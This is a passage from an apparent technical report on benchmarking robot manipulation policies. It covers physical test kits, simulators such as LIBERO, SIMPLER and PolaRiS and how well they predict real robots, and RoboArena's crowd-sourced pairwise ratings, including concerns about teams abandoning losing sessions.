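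Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) also warn in *ManipulationNet* that when a laboratory reports its own results in a paper or a video, readers can't be sure that it followed the procedure or included its failures. Competitions solve this by having judges watch, but few teams can travel to them. ManipulationNet tries to provide a similar check without the travel by sending out kits and having a central committee judge the results.

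One kit is a transparent board with holes for steel pegs of five shapes. Each shape has four holes, with gaps of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.02 millimetres, so the same board can test both imprecise and very precise robots. Another task is threading a cable through clips, which teams print themselves from files because the task needs less precision. Other tasks include clearing 16 of the YCB objects from a table a few at a time, and arranging coloured blocks according to words or pictures.

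A result comes about as follows:

1. The team registers, receives the kit and sets up its own robot. It connects a separate camera to ManipulationNet's client, a program that runs on the team's computer.
2. When the team starts the client, the organisers' server records that a trial has begun. Each team has a limited number of trials in a given period.
3. The server sends a one-time code, and the team shows it to the camera. A video made earlier could not contain this code.
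4. The server sends any instructions, such as a cable route, and the robot attempts the task while the client reports its progress. At random moments the server asks for a hash of the current video frame. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one byte of the file gives a different hash.
5. At the end, the client sends a hash of the whole video and then uploads the video. A slow connection doesn't matter, because the server already has the hashes and would detect any later edit.
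6. Judges check that the code is visible, that the files match their hashes, and that the events in the video match the progress reports. They then score every team's performance by the same rules and, if the team consents, publish the result.

These steps make it hard to fake or edit a video, though a hash can't show whether somebody out of shot was steering the robot. They offer less protection against selective reporting, because ManipulationNet's instructions for the client allow teams to discard a run they are unhappy with before uploading it. If a robot has a 50% chance of a good run and its team may try three times, the chance of at least one good run to publish is 87.5%. The server records every start, so the organisers could publish the number of discarded runs beside each score.

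The kits fix the objects, the task and the scoring, but each team still chooses its own arm, gripper, cameras and lighting. The score is for the complete robot system, so a better gripper can raise it as much as a better policy can. Such scores can be used to forecast what robots will be able to do, but they don't show how fast policies are improving. Chen and colleagues give the peg board's manufacturing tolerance as within 0.02 millimetres, the same size as the tightest gap, so the hardest holes may not be equally hard on every board.

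Chen and colleagues want ManipulationNet to become a long-term record of what robots can do, and the wide range of difficulty among its tasks should help delay saturation. So far they have published only preliminary baseline scores, from methods built separately for each task. Measuring a trend will take several years of entries.

### Standard workstations and a standard for walking

UMI-Bench standardises more of the laboratory than ManipulationNet does. It tests policies trained with the Universal Manipulation Interface, a hand-held gripper with a camera that people use to record demonstrations without a robot. UMI-Bench specifies the arm, gripper, camera mount, lighting and a 1.2-by-1-metre table with a grid of 5-centimetre squares for placing objects. A file and a picture define each trial's starting scene, so another laboratory can rebuild it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that operators'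 habits, drifting calibration and changes in light can still affect the results. This control also makes the test narrow, since it excludes every robot that doesn't fit the workstation.

Standards bodies have also begun to cover newer kinds of robots. On 24 July 2026, ISO, the international standards organisation, approved ISO 18646-5, a standard for testing how legged robots move (ISO, 2026). The tests mainly apply to complete machines and are not meant for checking safety. They include stairs, slopes and obstacles as well as level ground, according to the Russian news report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (Jin, 2026).

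Shared test methods could eventually make manufacturers' figures comparable. But ISO's final draft did not specify which aspects of performance to test for each type of robot, so two manufacturers could both follow it and publish figures for different things. An established test may also fail on a new kind of machine. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) cites experiments in which an older ISO test of how precisely an industrial arm returns to the same position did not give consistent results on a humanoid robot.

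### Tuning to the test

The more exactly a benchmark fixes its setup, the easier it is to prepare for that setup alone. A team with ManipulationNet's peg board can practise on the same 20 holes for months, and its score may rise without its robot getting better at fitting parts together in general. The higher score would still look like progress on a chart. *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to benchmarks built around fixed sets of objects.

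Yakefu and colleagues concede that teams could tune their policies to RoboChallenge's fixed starting scenes, but say they have not seen this happen. They had tested only five entries by then, two of them their own, so there had been little opportunity for it. ManipulationNet guards against such tuning better because its server reveals the cable routes, table layouts and block instructions only during the trial, so a team can practise the type of task but not the exact case. This does not help with the peg board, where the holes and their order stay the same.

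Gläßer and colleagues go further and generate the whole scene at random. Their test uses KALLAX, an IKEA shelf unit with twelve compartments. A program leaves six compartments empty, fills the others with doors, drawers and other inserts, and can choose objects from the YCB set to hide inside. Each scene has a number, called a seed, from which any laboratory can rebuild it. They tried the method with two robots, a wheeled Stretch and a four-legged Spot, in two laboratories.

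Random scenes require more trials, because one robot may happen to get easier scenes than the other. For the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the number of scenes each robot needs is approximately

K = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(1 − p)σ² + B/J] / δ²

Here δ is the gap in success rate to detect, σ is the standard deviation of a robot's true success rate from scene to scene, and p is the fraction of scenes that both robots attempt. B is the chance variation within a scene, and J is the number of attempts at each task. More attempts reduce only the B/J term. To reduce the effect of easy and hard scenes, the laboratories have to use more scenes or test both robots in more of the same ones.

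For example, if each scene has one task, the average success rate is 50%, σ is 20 percentage points and the robot attempts each task five times, then B is 0.21. Detecting a 10-point gap takes about 129 scenes (645 trials) per robot if the two laboratories draw different scenes, and about 66 scenes (330 trials) if they use the same ones. Someone has to rearrange the shelf for every scene, so using the same scenes also roughly halves that work.

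Sharing scenes saves work, but teams that see them in advance could again tune their policies to them. Gläßer and colleagues therefore suggest sharing only some. To measure a trend over several years, a laboratory could run old and new policies on the same freshly drawn scenes. This would keep the comparison fair and give no one time to practise, but the old policies must still run and the IKEA shelf used in the scenes must still be available.

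## Simulated tests from LIBERO to PolaRiS and how well they predict real robots

Every laboratory can test in the same simulated kitchen, and can rerun a 2023 policy there in 2026. That would give forecasters the long, consistent record that physical tests lack, provided that simulated scores rise in proportion to improvements in real robots.

### What a simulator computes

A simulator stores the position, orientation and speed of every object and robot joint, and updates these numbers in small steps. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, use 500 steps per simulated second. One cycle goes roughly like this:

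1. The policy receives an image and outputs a movement, such as a new position for the gripper.
2. A controller converts the movement into a torque at each joint. A common rule is torque = K_p × (target angle − current angle) − K_d × joint speed, where K_p is the stiffness and K_d the damping.
3. The simulator finds the shapes that touch and calculates the forces that stop them passing through each other. Friction resists sliding, up to a limit proportional to how hard the surfaces press together.
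4. The simulator moves everything forward by one step, and repeats steps 2 and 3 until the next image is due.
5. It renders the new image, and the policy chooses its next movement.

Contact is hard to simulate accurately because it depends on physical properties that nobody has measured. Li and colleagues assigned friction according to each object's material, and took many densities from GPT-4 or a Google search. When they varied mass and friction within plausible limits, success rates changed by up to 15%. Most simulated tests leave out cloth, food and liquids.

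Real cameras also add noise and blur, and the real world keeps moving while a policy computes. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot. The simulator paused while the model made each decision, which took more than 30 seconds. Its 36% success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well it would handle moving objects, such as a cup rolling off a table.

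Rendered images may be the largest source of error for simple tasks. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of the images from those of the physics by mixing real and simulated parts in one trial. The policy did as well as before with real images and simulated arm movements, but its performance fell by about 25% with simulated images and real arm movements. Some of that fall may come from simulated contact, because the objects were real in the first experiment and simulated in the second.

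### LIBERO's rise to saturation

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark from 2023 in which a robot arm does household tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Its designers wanted to study how robots carry knowledge from one task to the next, but it became the usual test for generalist policies. Developers fine-tune a policy on LIBERO's own demonstrations, run it 50 times on each task, and report the average success rate over four groups of tasks, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

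*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenVLA, from 2024, a score of 76.5% on LIBERO. It gives 94.2% for Physical Intelligence's π0 policy and 97.6% for the best version of OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 successor to OpenVLA. *ΔWAM* (2026) puts the best reported score at 98.6%. The remaining differences are small enough for testing methods to matter. For example, *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) lists LIBERO scores from several papers that each used its own testing procedure.

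The scores rose so high partly because the test is close to the training data. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that a LIBERO test task has the same instruction, objects, surroundings and goal as its training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice in the image. A policy can therefore do well by repeating the demonstrated movement with minor corrections.

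### What small changes did to the scores

LIBERO-PRO changes the objects in LIBERO, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO nearly always failed when objects moved or the task changed slightly. On the Goal tasks with objects in new positions, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0%, while π0.5, the successor to π0, scored 38%, a difference that did not show up in the original LIBERO scores.

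In one trial, Zhou, Xu and colleagues replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, and the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle altogether, the gripper closed on air at the usual spot. When they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot moved almost as it did with the real instruction. One policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in a single instruction.

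Fei and colleagues tested ten policies, four of them versions of OpenVLA, under seven kinds of change. The last column averages their results over all ten:

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 97.1% | 94.2% | – |
| Camera position | 1.1% | 59.7% | 15.8% | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1% | 37.2% | 6.6% | 60 |
| Image noise | 19.3% | 76.7% | 79.4% | 40 |
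| Object layout | 31.6% | 77.1% | 70.4% | 30 |
| Light | 4.4% | 85.8% | 79.6% | 30 |
| Wording | 26.8% | 81.5% | 61.0% | 25 |
| Background | 25.3% | 92.4% | 78.5% | 23 |

Some of these changes are large. The camera can move to twice its original distance or swing round the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, and a person steering the arm through that camera might struggle too. The results for wording are more informative. New wording lowered success relatively little, but this is weak evidence of language understanding, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object tasks with no instruction at all, and much worse only on the Long ones. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often went for the original object.

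So a score of 97% on LIBERO mostly measures how reliably a policy reproduces practised movements in a nearly unchanged scene. A factory with fixed lighting and fixtures might pay for that skill, but it is much narrower than the ability to do household tasks on request, which a reader might infer from the score.

Jain and colleagues also compared LIBERO scores with real performance. They fine-tuned policies on LIBERO's largest collection of tasks and ran 4,500 simulated trials of each. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although they ranged from poor to good on a real robot.

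Scores on the harder versions are also approaching the maximum. The best unmodified policy that Fei and colleagues tested on LIBERO-Plus, their benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, was a version of OpenVLA-OFT that scored 69.6% overall. Further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised another version from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score with a changed camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but its score with a changed starting pose reached only 30.3%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% overall and 96.2% for changed starting poses. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) instead measures how far each policy falls below its own score on the unaltered test. This isolates robustness, but a policy that fails every task on both tests would show no drop.

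### How SIMPLER recreates a real test

LIBERO's scenes don't correspond to any particular laboratory. SIMPLER, which Li and colleagues released in 2024, recreates existing tests of two real robots, Google's mobile robot and the WidowX arm. It runs policies trained on real data, so their scores can't be the result of training in the simulator.

Li and colleagues first made the simulated arm move like the real one. They replayed recorded commands from real demonstrations in simulation and adjusted stiffness and damping until the simulated gripper followed nearly the same path as the real one. When the simulation used the real controller's settings instead, the gripper missed a can that the real one had picked up.

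Li and colleagues then matched the simulated images to real ones. For the background, they used a photograph of the real room with the robot and movable objects edited out. They also projected photographs of the real objects onto the simulated ones and adjusted the colours of the simulated arm. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded with the original arm colours but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the adjusted versions.

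On the drawer tasks, adding a realistic drawer to the photographic background while leaving the arm unrealistic made the simulated ranking of policies less accurate. The ranking was most accurate when the background, drawer and arm all matched the real scene.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose four policies, A to D, have these success rates on a real robot and in two simulators:

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
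|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 60% | 95% |

The Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If Rᵢ is the real score of policy i, Sᵢ its simulated score, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages, then

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The correlation is 1 when the points fall exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Simulator X has a correlation of 0.93, even though it wrongly ranks B above C and scores the policies 17.5 points too low on average. Simulator Y ranks the policies correctly but has a lower correlation, 0.88, because its scores bunch up near the top.

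A rank correlation looks only at the order. It gives Simulator X 0.8, and would do so whether B and C differed by ten points in reality or by one. Li and colleagues wanted a measure that counts serious errors more heavily, since a one-point difference may be chance. They proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ [ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| if the simulator puts i and j in the wrong order, otherwise 0 ]

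A policy's worst ranking error is the largest gap in real scores between it and any policy that the simulator puts in the wrong order with it. The MMRV is the average of these errors over all policies. Simulator X swaps B and C, whose real scores differ by 0.10, and ranks A and D correctly, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0)/4 = 0.05. Simulator Y's MMRV is 0, the best possible value.

SIMPLER's results on the Google robot are close to those of the imaginary Simulator X. Averaged over three kinds of task and six policies, the correlation was 0.924 and the MMRV was 0.056. Checking how closely a policy's outputs match recorded human movements takes far fewer resources, but its correlation was only 0.308.

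The choice of policies probably made SIMPLER's results agree better with real-robot results. Three of the six policies were versions of RT-1, taken from the beginning of training, 15% of the way through and the end. An almost untrained policy fails nearly everywhere, so most simulators would rank it near the bottom. Forecasters usually need to compare good policies with slightly better ones, which is harder.

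SIMPLER also can't test most newer policies, because they usually rely on a camera on the robot's wrist and SIMPLER's photographic background works only for a fixed camera.

### PolaRiS

PolaRiS solves the camera problem by building a 3D model of the room. The user films the scene for two to five minutes, with a printed board in view to give the scale. Software then represents the scene as many small coloured disks and adjusts their positions, sizes and colours until images rendered from them match the film. This method, called Gaussian splatting, can produce a realistic view from any angle, including that of a moving wrist camera. The software also extracts solid surfaces from the disks for the physics calculations.

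The user scans the robot separately, and the software attaches the disks from that scan to the robot's joints so that they move with the arm. A generative model makes the objects from photographs. Finally, the user arranges the scene and defines what counts as success. Jain and colleagues say the human work takes less than 20 minutes per scene.

After real-world training alone, the policies' simulated scores were too unreliable to rank them, so Jain and colleagues trained every policy for another 1,000 steps on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in scenes that were not in the test. A few hundred steps considerably improved the agreement between simulated and real results, but too many made it worse.

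This makes PolaRiS awkward for historical comparisons. Each old policy needs the same preparation, which requires access to its weights, and the policy being tested then differs slightly from the one its developers released.

For the main experiment, Jain and colleagues built six scenes both physically and in simulation, and ran 20 real and 50 simulated trials of each policy in each scene. Real and simulated progress scores had an average correlation of 0.9, and 0.81 in the worst scene. The simulated scores also correlated at 0.98 with results from RoboArena's volunteer laboratories.

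These are the best results so far for policies of this kind, but they come from few policies. Jain and colleagues name four, one of which seems to appear in two versions, which would make five. With five policies, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.9 runs from about 0.09 to 0.99. Agreement across six scenes makes the low end less likely, though the scenes don't add new policies. The tasks involved only rigid objects, and Jain and colleagues say PolaRiS can't replace real tests, especially for soft objects and complicated contact.

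### RoboLab and X2Real

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, deal with saturation by making the tasks new to the policies. Their 120 simulated tasks involve picking up and placing objects, sometimes with instructions that require counting or spatial reasoning. The five policies they tested had trained on real recordings from the DROID dataset and none from RoboLab:

| Policy | Success rate | Average progress score |
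|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST | 15.5% | 27% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 7.2% | 17% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 12% |
| PaliGemma | 3.4% | 10% |

This leaves plenty of room for improvement. Yang, Dagli and colleagues also report that the results correlate with real-world benchmarks. The difficulty labels are less convincing, since π0.5 succeeded in 29.7% of trials on "simple" tasks and 31.5% on "moderate" ones. The labels come from a formula based on a task's number of steps and the skills it requires, and a task that looks simple to a person may be hard for a policy.

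Two related policies, π0 and π0-FAST, rank in opposite order on LIBERO and RoboLab. π0 scores 94.2% on LIBERO and π0-FAST scores 85.5%, but on RoboLab π0-FAST succeeds three times as often as π0. Both results may be correct, because the policies were trained differently for the two tests, but a forecaster has to choose which result to use as a measure of progress.

X2Real, from September 2026, covers a wider range of abilities. Its 44 tasks include using tools, remembering a sequence and coordinating two arms. X Square Robot keeps training and test scenes separate, and varies the lighting, objects and layout. The best of four policies, an internal X Square Robot one, succeeded in 53.9% of trials in scenes like those from training and 34.3% in varied ones.

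The report gives a correlation of 0.84 between simulated and real results, but this comes from a single policy on eight tasks, so it isn't comparable to the figure for PolaRiS. It shows that tasks that are hard on the real robot also tend to be hard in simulation. Checking whether X2Real ranks different policies correctly would require testing several policies both in simulation and on real robots, as in SIMPLER and PolaRiS.

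The 0.84 is also for progress scores, and for success rates the correlation is 0.74. On the five easier tasks alone, it is 0.96. Most of the disagreement between simulated and real results comes from three tasks that need precision, even though X Square Robot had matched the arm's movements to within millimetres. The robot placed a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real trials but in no simulated ones. In simulation, the legs of the glasses tended to fold after a failed attempt, and the policy couldn't recover. The company's internal policy did this task in 95% of simulated trials after training on simulated demonstrations, so the task was possible in the simulator.

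A policy can behave differently in simulation and on a real robot even when its success rates are similar. The same policy put a spoon in a bowl in 100% of real trials and 80% of simulated ones. The real robot picked up the spoon on the first try, while the simulated one typically needed many attempts.

### Order, success rate and rate of improvement

The evidence is strongest for simulators' ability to rank policies correctly. SIMPLER and PolaRiS both do this fairly well for rigid objects when the policies differ a lot. That may be enough for a developer choosing between two training methods, and Li and colleagues say they aim for relative performance.

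Simulated and real success rates agree less well. In one SIMPLER experiment on drawers, they still differed by about 14 percentage points after the researchers had matched all the images. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring this difference directly, along with the difference between the simulated and real robots' paths, which would have revealed the repeated attempts with the spoon. They also propose estimating the probability that the real success rate exceeds some threshold, given the simulated one. None of these measures covers change over time.

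Forecasters need the rate of improvement, and a simulator can get this badly wrong even when it ranks every policy correctly. Suppose the four policies in the example came out a year apart, from A in 2023 to D in 2026. On the real robot, success rose by 20 points, then 10, then 30. In Simulator Y, it rose by 30, then 10, then 5. Anyone extending the simulated trend would predict that progress was nearly over, just after the real robot's largest yearly gain. Converting to log-odds doesn't fix this, because the gain from the first year to the last still rises on the real robot, from 0.98 to 1.39, and falls in the simulator, from 1.39 to 0.75.

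A perfect Pearson correlation between simulated and real scores would be more useful than a perfect match in rankings, because real gains would then equal simulated gains times a constant factor. Forecasters would still have to estimate that factor from real trials, and it could change. If developers start training on simulated data or tuning their policies to a popular simulator, simulated scores will rise faster than real ones.

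SIMPLER gives a small example of a simulator's error changing as a policy improves. One of its largest gaps between simulated and real success was for RT-1 when it was 15% of the way through training. The simulator must therefore have mismeasured how much RT-1 improved before and after that point, although it ranked the policies well overall.

Two simulated tests can also show different amounts of improvement between the same two policies. From OpenVLA to ΔWAM, scores rose 22 points on LIBERO (76.5% to 98.2%) and 72 points on LIBERO-Plus (15.6% to 87.8%). In log-odds the gains are closer, at about 2.8 and 3.7, but the second is still about a third larger. We can't tell from either gain how much better ΔWAM would be in a real kitchen.

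### How far cheap trials help

The best argument for simulation is that it makes large, repeatable comparisons practical. The five-policy trend line from the discussion of Toyota's trials needed 38,500 trials and about 1,900 hours on a real robot. SIMPLER runs about seven times faster than real time on one consumer graphics card, which would cut this to about 275 hours, plus the policies' own computing time. Eleven cards could finish in about a day. Motors would not overheat, every policy would face identical scenes, and the software would score every trial by the same rule.

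Simulation can also test many conditions that would take too long to set up by hand. Tests in SIMPLER correctly predicted that new camera positions and table textures would hurt two versions of RT-1 more than new lighting. They also suggested that Octo-Base was unusually sensitive to the look of the robot's arm, which Li and colleagues confirmed by wrapping the real arm in gift paper.

All this reduces chance error but not the simulator's own errors. If the glasses task failed in all 1,000 simulated trials, Wilson's method would give a 95% interval of 0% to 0.4% for the simulated success rate, while the real robot would still succeed around 70% of the time.

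A simulated test that never changes is repeatable, but it will eventually saturate, as LIBERO did. X Square Robot plans to keep adding new scenes and tasks to X2Real, so comparing scores from different years will require rerunning the old policies on each new version. This is far cheaper in simulation than on a robot.

Real trials can correct some of the remaining error. X Square Robot cites a method called SureSim that combines many simulated trials with a few pairs of matching real and simulated ones. In its simplest form, the idea is

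estimated real success rate = simulated success rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

How much this saves depends on how well the simulator predicts individual trials. If the simulated and real outcomes differ in 20% of pairs, 50 pairs give a standard error of about 6 points, hardly better than the 7 points from 50 real trials alone. If they differ in 5% of pairs, the standard error falls to about 3 points. Evaluators also have to measure the correction again for every policy, because a simulator may underrate the 2026 policy by more or less than it underrated the 2023 policy.

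## RoboArena and comparison by volunteers in many laboratories

Correcting a simulator takes real trials, preferably in many different rooms. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), volunteers run such trials in their own laboratories, comparing two policies at a time. Both policies must face the same scene, one after the other, but the person running the robot decides everything else. Most shared tests instead try to make laboratories alike. The idea comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models.

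### One session

Every evaluator uses the robot setup from the DROID dataset: a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper, a camera on the wrist and at least one more beside the arm, all on a movable table. Several universities already had this setup. Policies trained on DROID data also work to some extent in rooms that do not appear in that data. The method depends on this, because evaluators in other laboratories could not test a policy that needed recordings from each new room.

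A session goes like this:

1. The evaluator's computer asks a central server for two policies. The server picks them at random and passes on only their network addresses, so the evaluator doesn't know which policies they are.
2. The evaluator moves the robot wherever they like, sets out some objects and types an instruction, such as "put the marker in the mug".
3. Policy A attempts the task until it succeeds or time runs out. The policy runs on its developer's own server, which receives the camera images over the internet and sends back movements.
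4. The evaluator puts the scene back as it was, and policy B attempts the same task.
5. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, says which one they preferred, and explains why in a sentence or two. The computer uploads all this with the recordings.

The preference can reflect differences that the scores miss. In one session, both policies closed a drawer most of the way and got the same score, but one went straight to the drawer, while the other turned aside to some plastic food halfway through before going back. In 11% of comparisons, the preference disagreed with the scores, which were either equal or favored the other policy. Preferences are therefore useful to a developer, but a rating based on them measures style as well as ability.

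For each comparison they run, evaluators get one comparison of their own policy elsewhere. Several institutions donate extra comparisons for teams without a robot. Before a new policy joins the pool, a trained person tries it on a few tasks and stops it if it moves dangerously.

### From preferences to ratings

The usual way to turn such comparisons into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

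P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

Suppose A wins 30 of its 40 comparisons with B. The best-fitting gap between their scores is ln(30/10) = 1.10, which gives A a 75% chance of winning. If B beats C twice as often as it loses, B's score is ln 2 = 0.69 above C's. A's score is then 1.79 above C's, so the model predicts that A would beat C 86% of the time, although the two have never been compared. This appeals to forecasters because a chain of comparisons could link a 2023 policy to a 2026 one, but the errors add up along the chain.

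The simple model treats all tasks alike. Atreya and colleagues sort the sessions into hidden categories of task, which their algorithm infers from the results. In category t, policy i completes the task with probability

q_i,t = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i + ψ_i,t − τ_t))

where τ_t is the difficulty of the category and ψ_i,t is any special strength or weakness of the policy there. A wins if it succeeds and B fails, so

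P(A preferred to B) = Σ_t ν_t × q_A,t × (1 − q_B,t)

where ν_t is the share of sessions in category t.

Take the marker and the mug, and say that A has an ability of 1, B has 0 and the task has a difficulty of 1. A then succeeds 50% of the time and B 27%. The first column of results below shows what happens in such a session, the next one uses a much harder task, and the last one returns to the original difficulty but gives A a weakness of −1.5 at this type of task:

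| Outcome | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 1, A weak at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 37% | 4.7% | 13% |
| Only B succeeds | 13% | 1.7% | 22% |
| Both succeed | 13% | 0.1% | 5% |
| Neither succeeds | 37% | 94% | 60% |

In this model, A wins about 2.7 times as often as B on both the easier and the harder task, because difficulty alone never changes that ratio. Difficulty does change how many sessions are wasted, and on the hard task nearly all of them are. Only the special strengths and weaknesses can put B ahead of A.

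With the default 60 categories and seven policies, the algorithm must estimate 420 strengths and weaknesses from only a few hundred preferences. It penalises large values to keep the estimates from becoming extreme. The public leaderboard uses a simpler method, the Bradley–Terry model with an allowance for ties and no task categories, according to *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026).

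### The 2025 study

For the original study, evaluators at seven universities ran 612 comparisons among seven policies. After each one, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The average progress scores from all the trials gave a reference ranking.

Atreya and colleagues then checked how well two less laborious methods recovered that ranking. One used only the 612 pairwise preferences. The other was a conventional test from earlier work, with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. The preferences produced a ranking considerably closer to the reference, and adding the task categories brought it closer still. About 100 comparisons, or 200 trials, were enough for a good ranking, while the conventional test used 308 trials.

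Part of this advantage comes from the study's design, because the reference ranking uses the same scenes as the preferences, and even includes the same trials, while the conventional test used other scenes. The study does support the claim that 17 tasks chosen by one team are a poor substitute for the hundreds that evaluators come up with on their own.

The seven policies also made a high correlation easy to get. In the data that Badithela and colleagues use, six of them have average progress scores between 35% and 46%, and the seventh, PG-Bin, has 5%. A test that gave the first six identical scores and PG-Bin a lower one would have a Pearson correlation of 0.97 with these averages.

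Telling the good policies apart is much harder. Badithela and colleagues developed a method that limits the chance of ranking any pair in the wrong order, here to 10%, and leaves policies tied when the data can't separate them. After 5,106 trials, it still could not separate the best five of the seven policies. The leaderboard's method always gives a complete order, but that order changed as data came in. PG-FSQ was second after 2,450 trials, and PG-Diff was second after 5,106. Badithela and colleagues say some of the leaderboard method's orderings are probably wrong, but they judge this by progress scores, and an evaluator may reasonably prefer the policy with the lower score.

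### The leaderboard in 2026

Claru, a data company, lists a RoboArena release dated 17 July 2026 with 3,883 sessions and 10,783 trials (*RoboArena Dataset Snapshot*, 2026). This count is second-hand. The project publishes its data on Hugging Face's *RoboArena* page, but the latest archived copy, from June, predates that release and shows only those of August 2025 and February 2026. Still, the count is consistent with RoboArena's pairwise comparisons. Excluding the original 612 sessions of seven trials each leaves 3,271 sessions and 6,499 trials, or almost exactly two trials per session.

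Badithela and colleagues rate fifteen policies with the leaderboard's method. These are seven of them:

| Policy | Rating | Average progress score | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 1.23 ± 0.31 | 60.6% | 58 |
| π0.5 | 0.64 ± 0.14 | 47.6% | 564 |
| π0-FAST | 0.50 ± 0.13 | 45.5% | 739 |
| FB-195k | 0.43 ± 0.74 | 47.9% | 8 |
| PG-Diff | 0.26 ± 0.13 | 40.4% | 751 |
| π0 | −0.14 ± 0.13 | 35.1% | 1,009 |
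| PG-Bin | −3.53 ± 0.23 | 4.7% | 629 |

DreamZero's lead of 0.59 over π0.5 means that evaluators would prefer DreamZero in about 64% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie. The margins look like standard errors, and if they are, the lead is only about 1.7 times its standard error. FB-195k ranks fourth of the fifteen policies based on eight comparisons. Some of the fifteen later left the leaderboard because they had too few comparisons.

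Paxton's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that by June 2026 a policy from the Chinese company Spirit was competing with DreamZero for first place, though its ranking was also based on few comparisons. Paxton notes that teams now submit far more policies than the available evaluators can test well.

Other researchers already use the ratings as a reference. *MESA* (2026), a simulated benchmark, compares its results with RoboArena's, much as PolaRiS did. MESA and RoboArena both rank π0.5 and π0-FAST highest, but they disagree about the order of two policies in the middle. Because the ratings are so uncertain, it's hard to say whether the simulator or the leaderboard is wrong about those two.

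### Unfinished evaluations

In mid-June 2026, Pertsch (2026), one of RoboArena's maintainers, wrote in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that they had found some evidence of manipulation over the previous weeks, partly through reports from other roboticists, and had taken steps against it. Paxton describes the problem as teams volunteering to evaluate policies but often not completing all their assigned evaluations.

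Abandoning losing sessions can raise a policy's rating a lot. Suppose a team's policy is as good as its rivals, and the team abandons half of the sessions in which it loses. Out of 100 sessions, 50 wins and 25 losses remain. The apparent win rate is 67%, and the rating rises by ln 2, or 0.69, which is five times the gap between π0.5 and π0-FAST.

The policies are unnamed, and Paxton doesn't explain how a team would know which sessions to drop. Teams host their own policies, so a team that also evaluates might see when its own server is in use. The central server cancels any session that takes too long, because robots and networks sometimes fail, and a deliberately abandoned session would look much like a failure. The 2025 study had warned about dishonest evaluators, but its examples were random preferences and misleading comments, not dropped sessions.

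The leaderboard now marks entries with few samples, which warns readers about chance error. But a policy with a thousand comparisons would go unmarked even if its team had chosen which ones to complete. To address this, the maintainers would need to publish how many assigned sessions each team left unfinished, or assign the sessions that involve a team's policy to people outside that team.

Chatbot Arena has had a similar problem on a larger scale. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies privately tested many variants of their models there, including 27 from Meta before the release of Llama 4, and published the scores they liked. LMArena, which operates the site, disputes parts of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It did agree that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until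 the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Two thousand comparisons for a single robot policy would be more than half of all the sessions RoboArena had by July 2026.

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboColosseum* that students and volunteers can't keep such a network going because they have their own research to do. The team instead hired up to 30 full-time operators and ran 5,699 comparisons on several kinds of robot at 124 sites in 41 days.

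### Ratings as a measure of progress

Ratings have no fixed zero because only the gaps between policies affect the predictions. The method therefore has to choose an average, and the fifteen ratings in the AnyRank data add up to zero. If PG-Bin left the pool and the other gaps stayed the same, every remaining rating would fall by 0.25 without any new trials. This makes a chart of the top rating over time close to meaningless. A better measure for forecasters is the gap to a policy that stays in the pool. For example, DreamZero is 1.36 above π0.

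Such a gap is still a poor measure of what a robot can do. If preferences followed success exactly, a gap of 1.36 could mean a rise in the success rate from 5% to 17% or from 50% to 80%. In RoboColosseum, the generalist policy MolmoAct2 had the best relative score among five such policies in all six categories of task, between 58% and 77%, where 50% is average, but it completed between 6% and 13% of the tasks.

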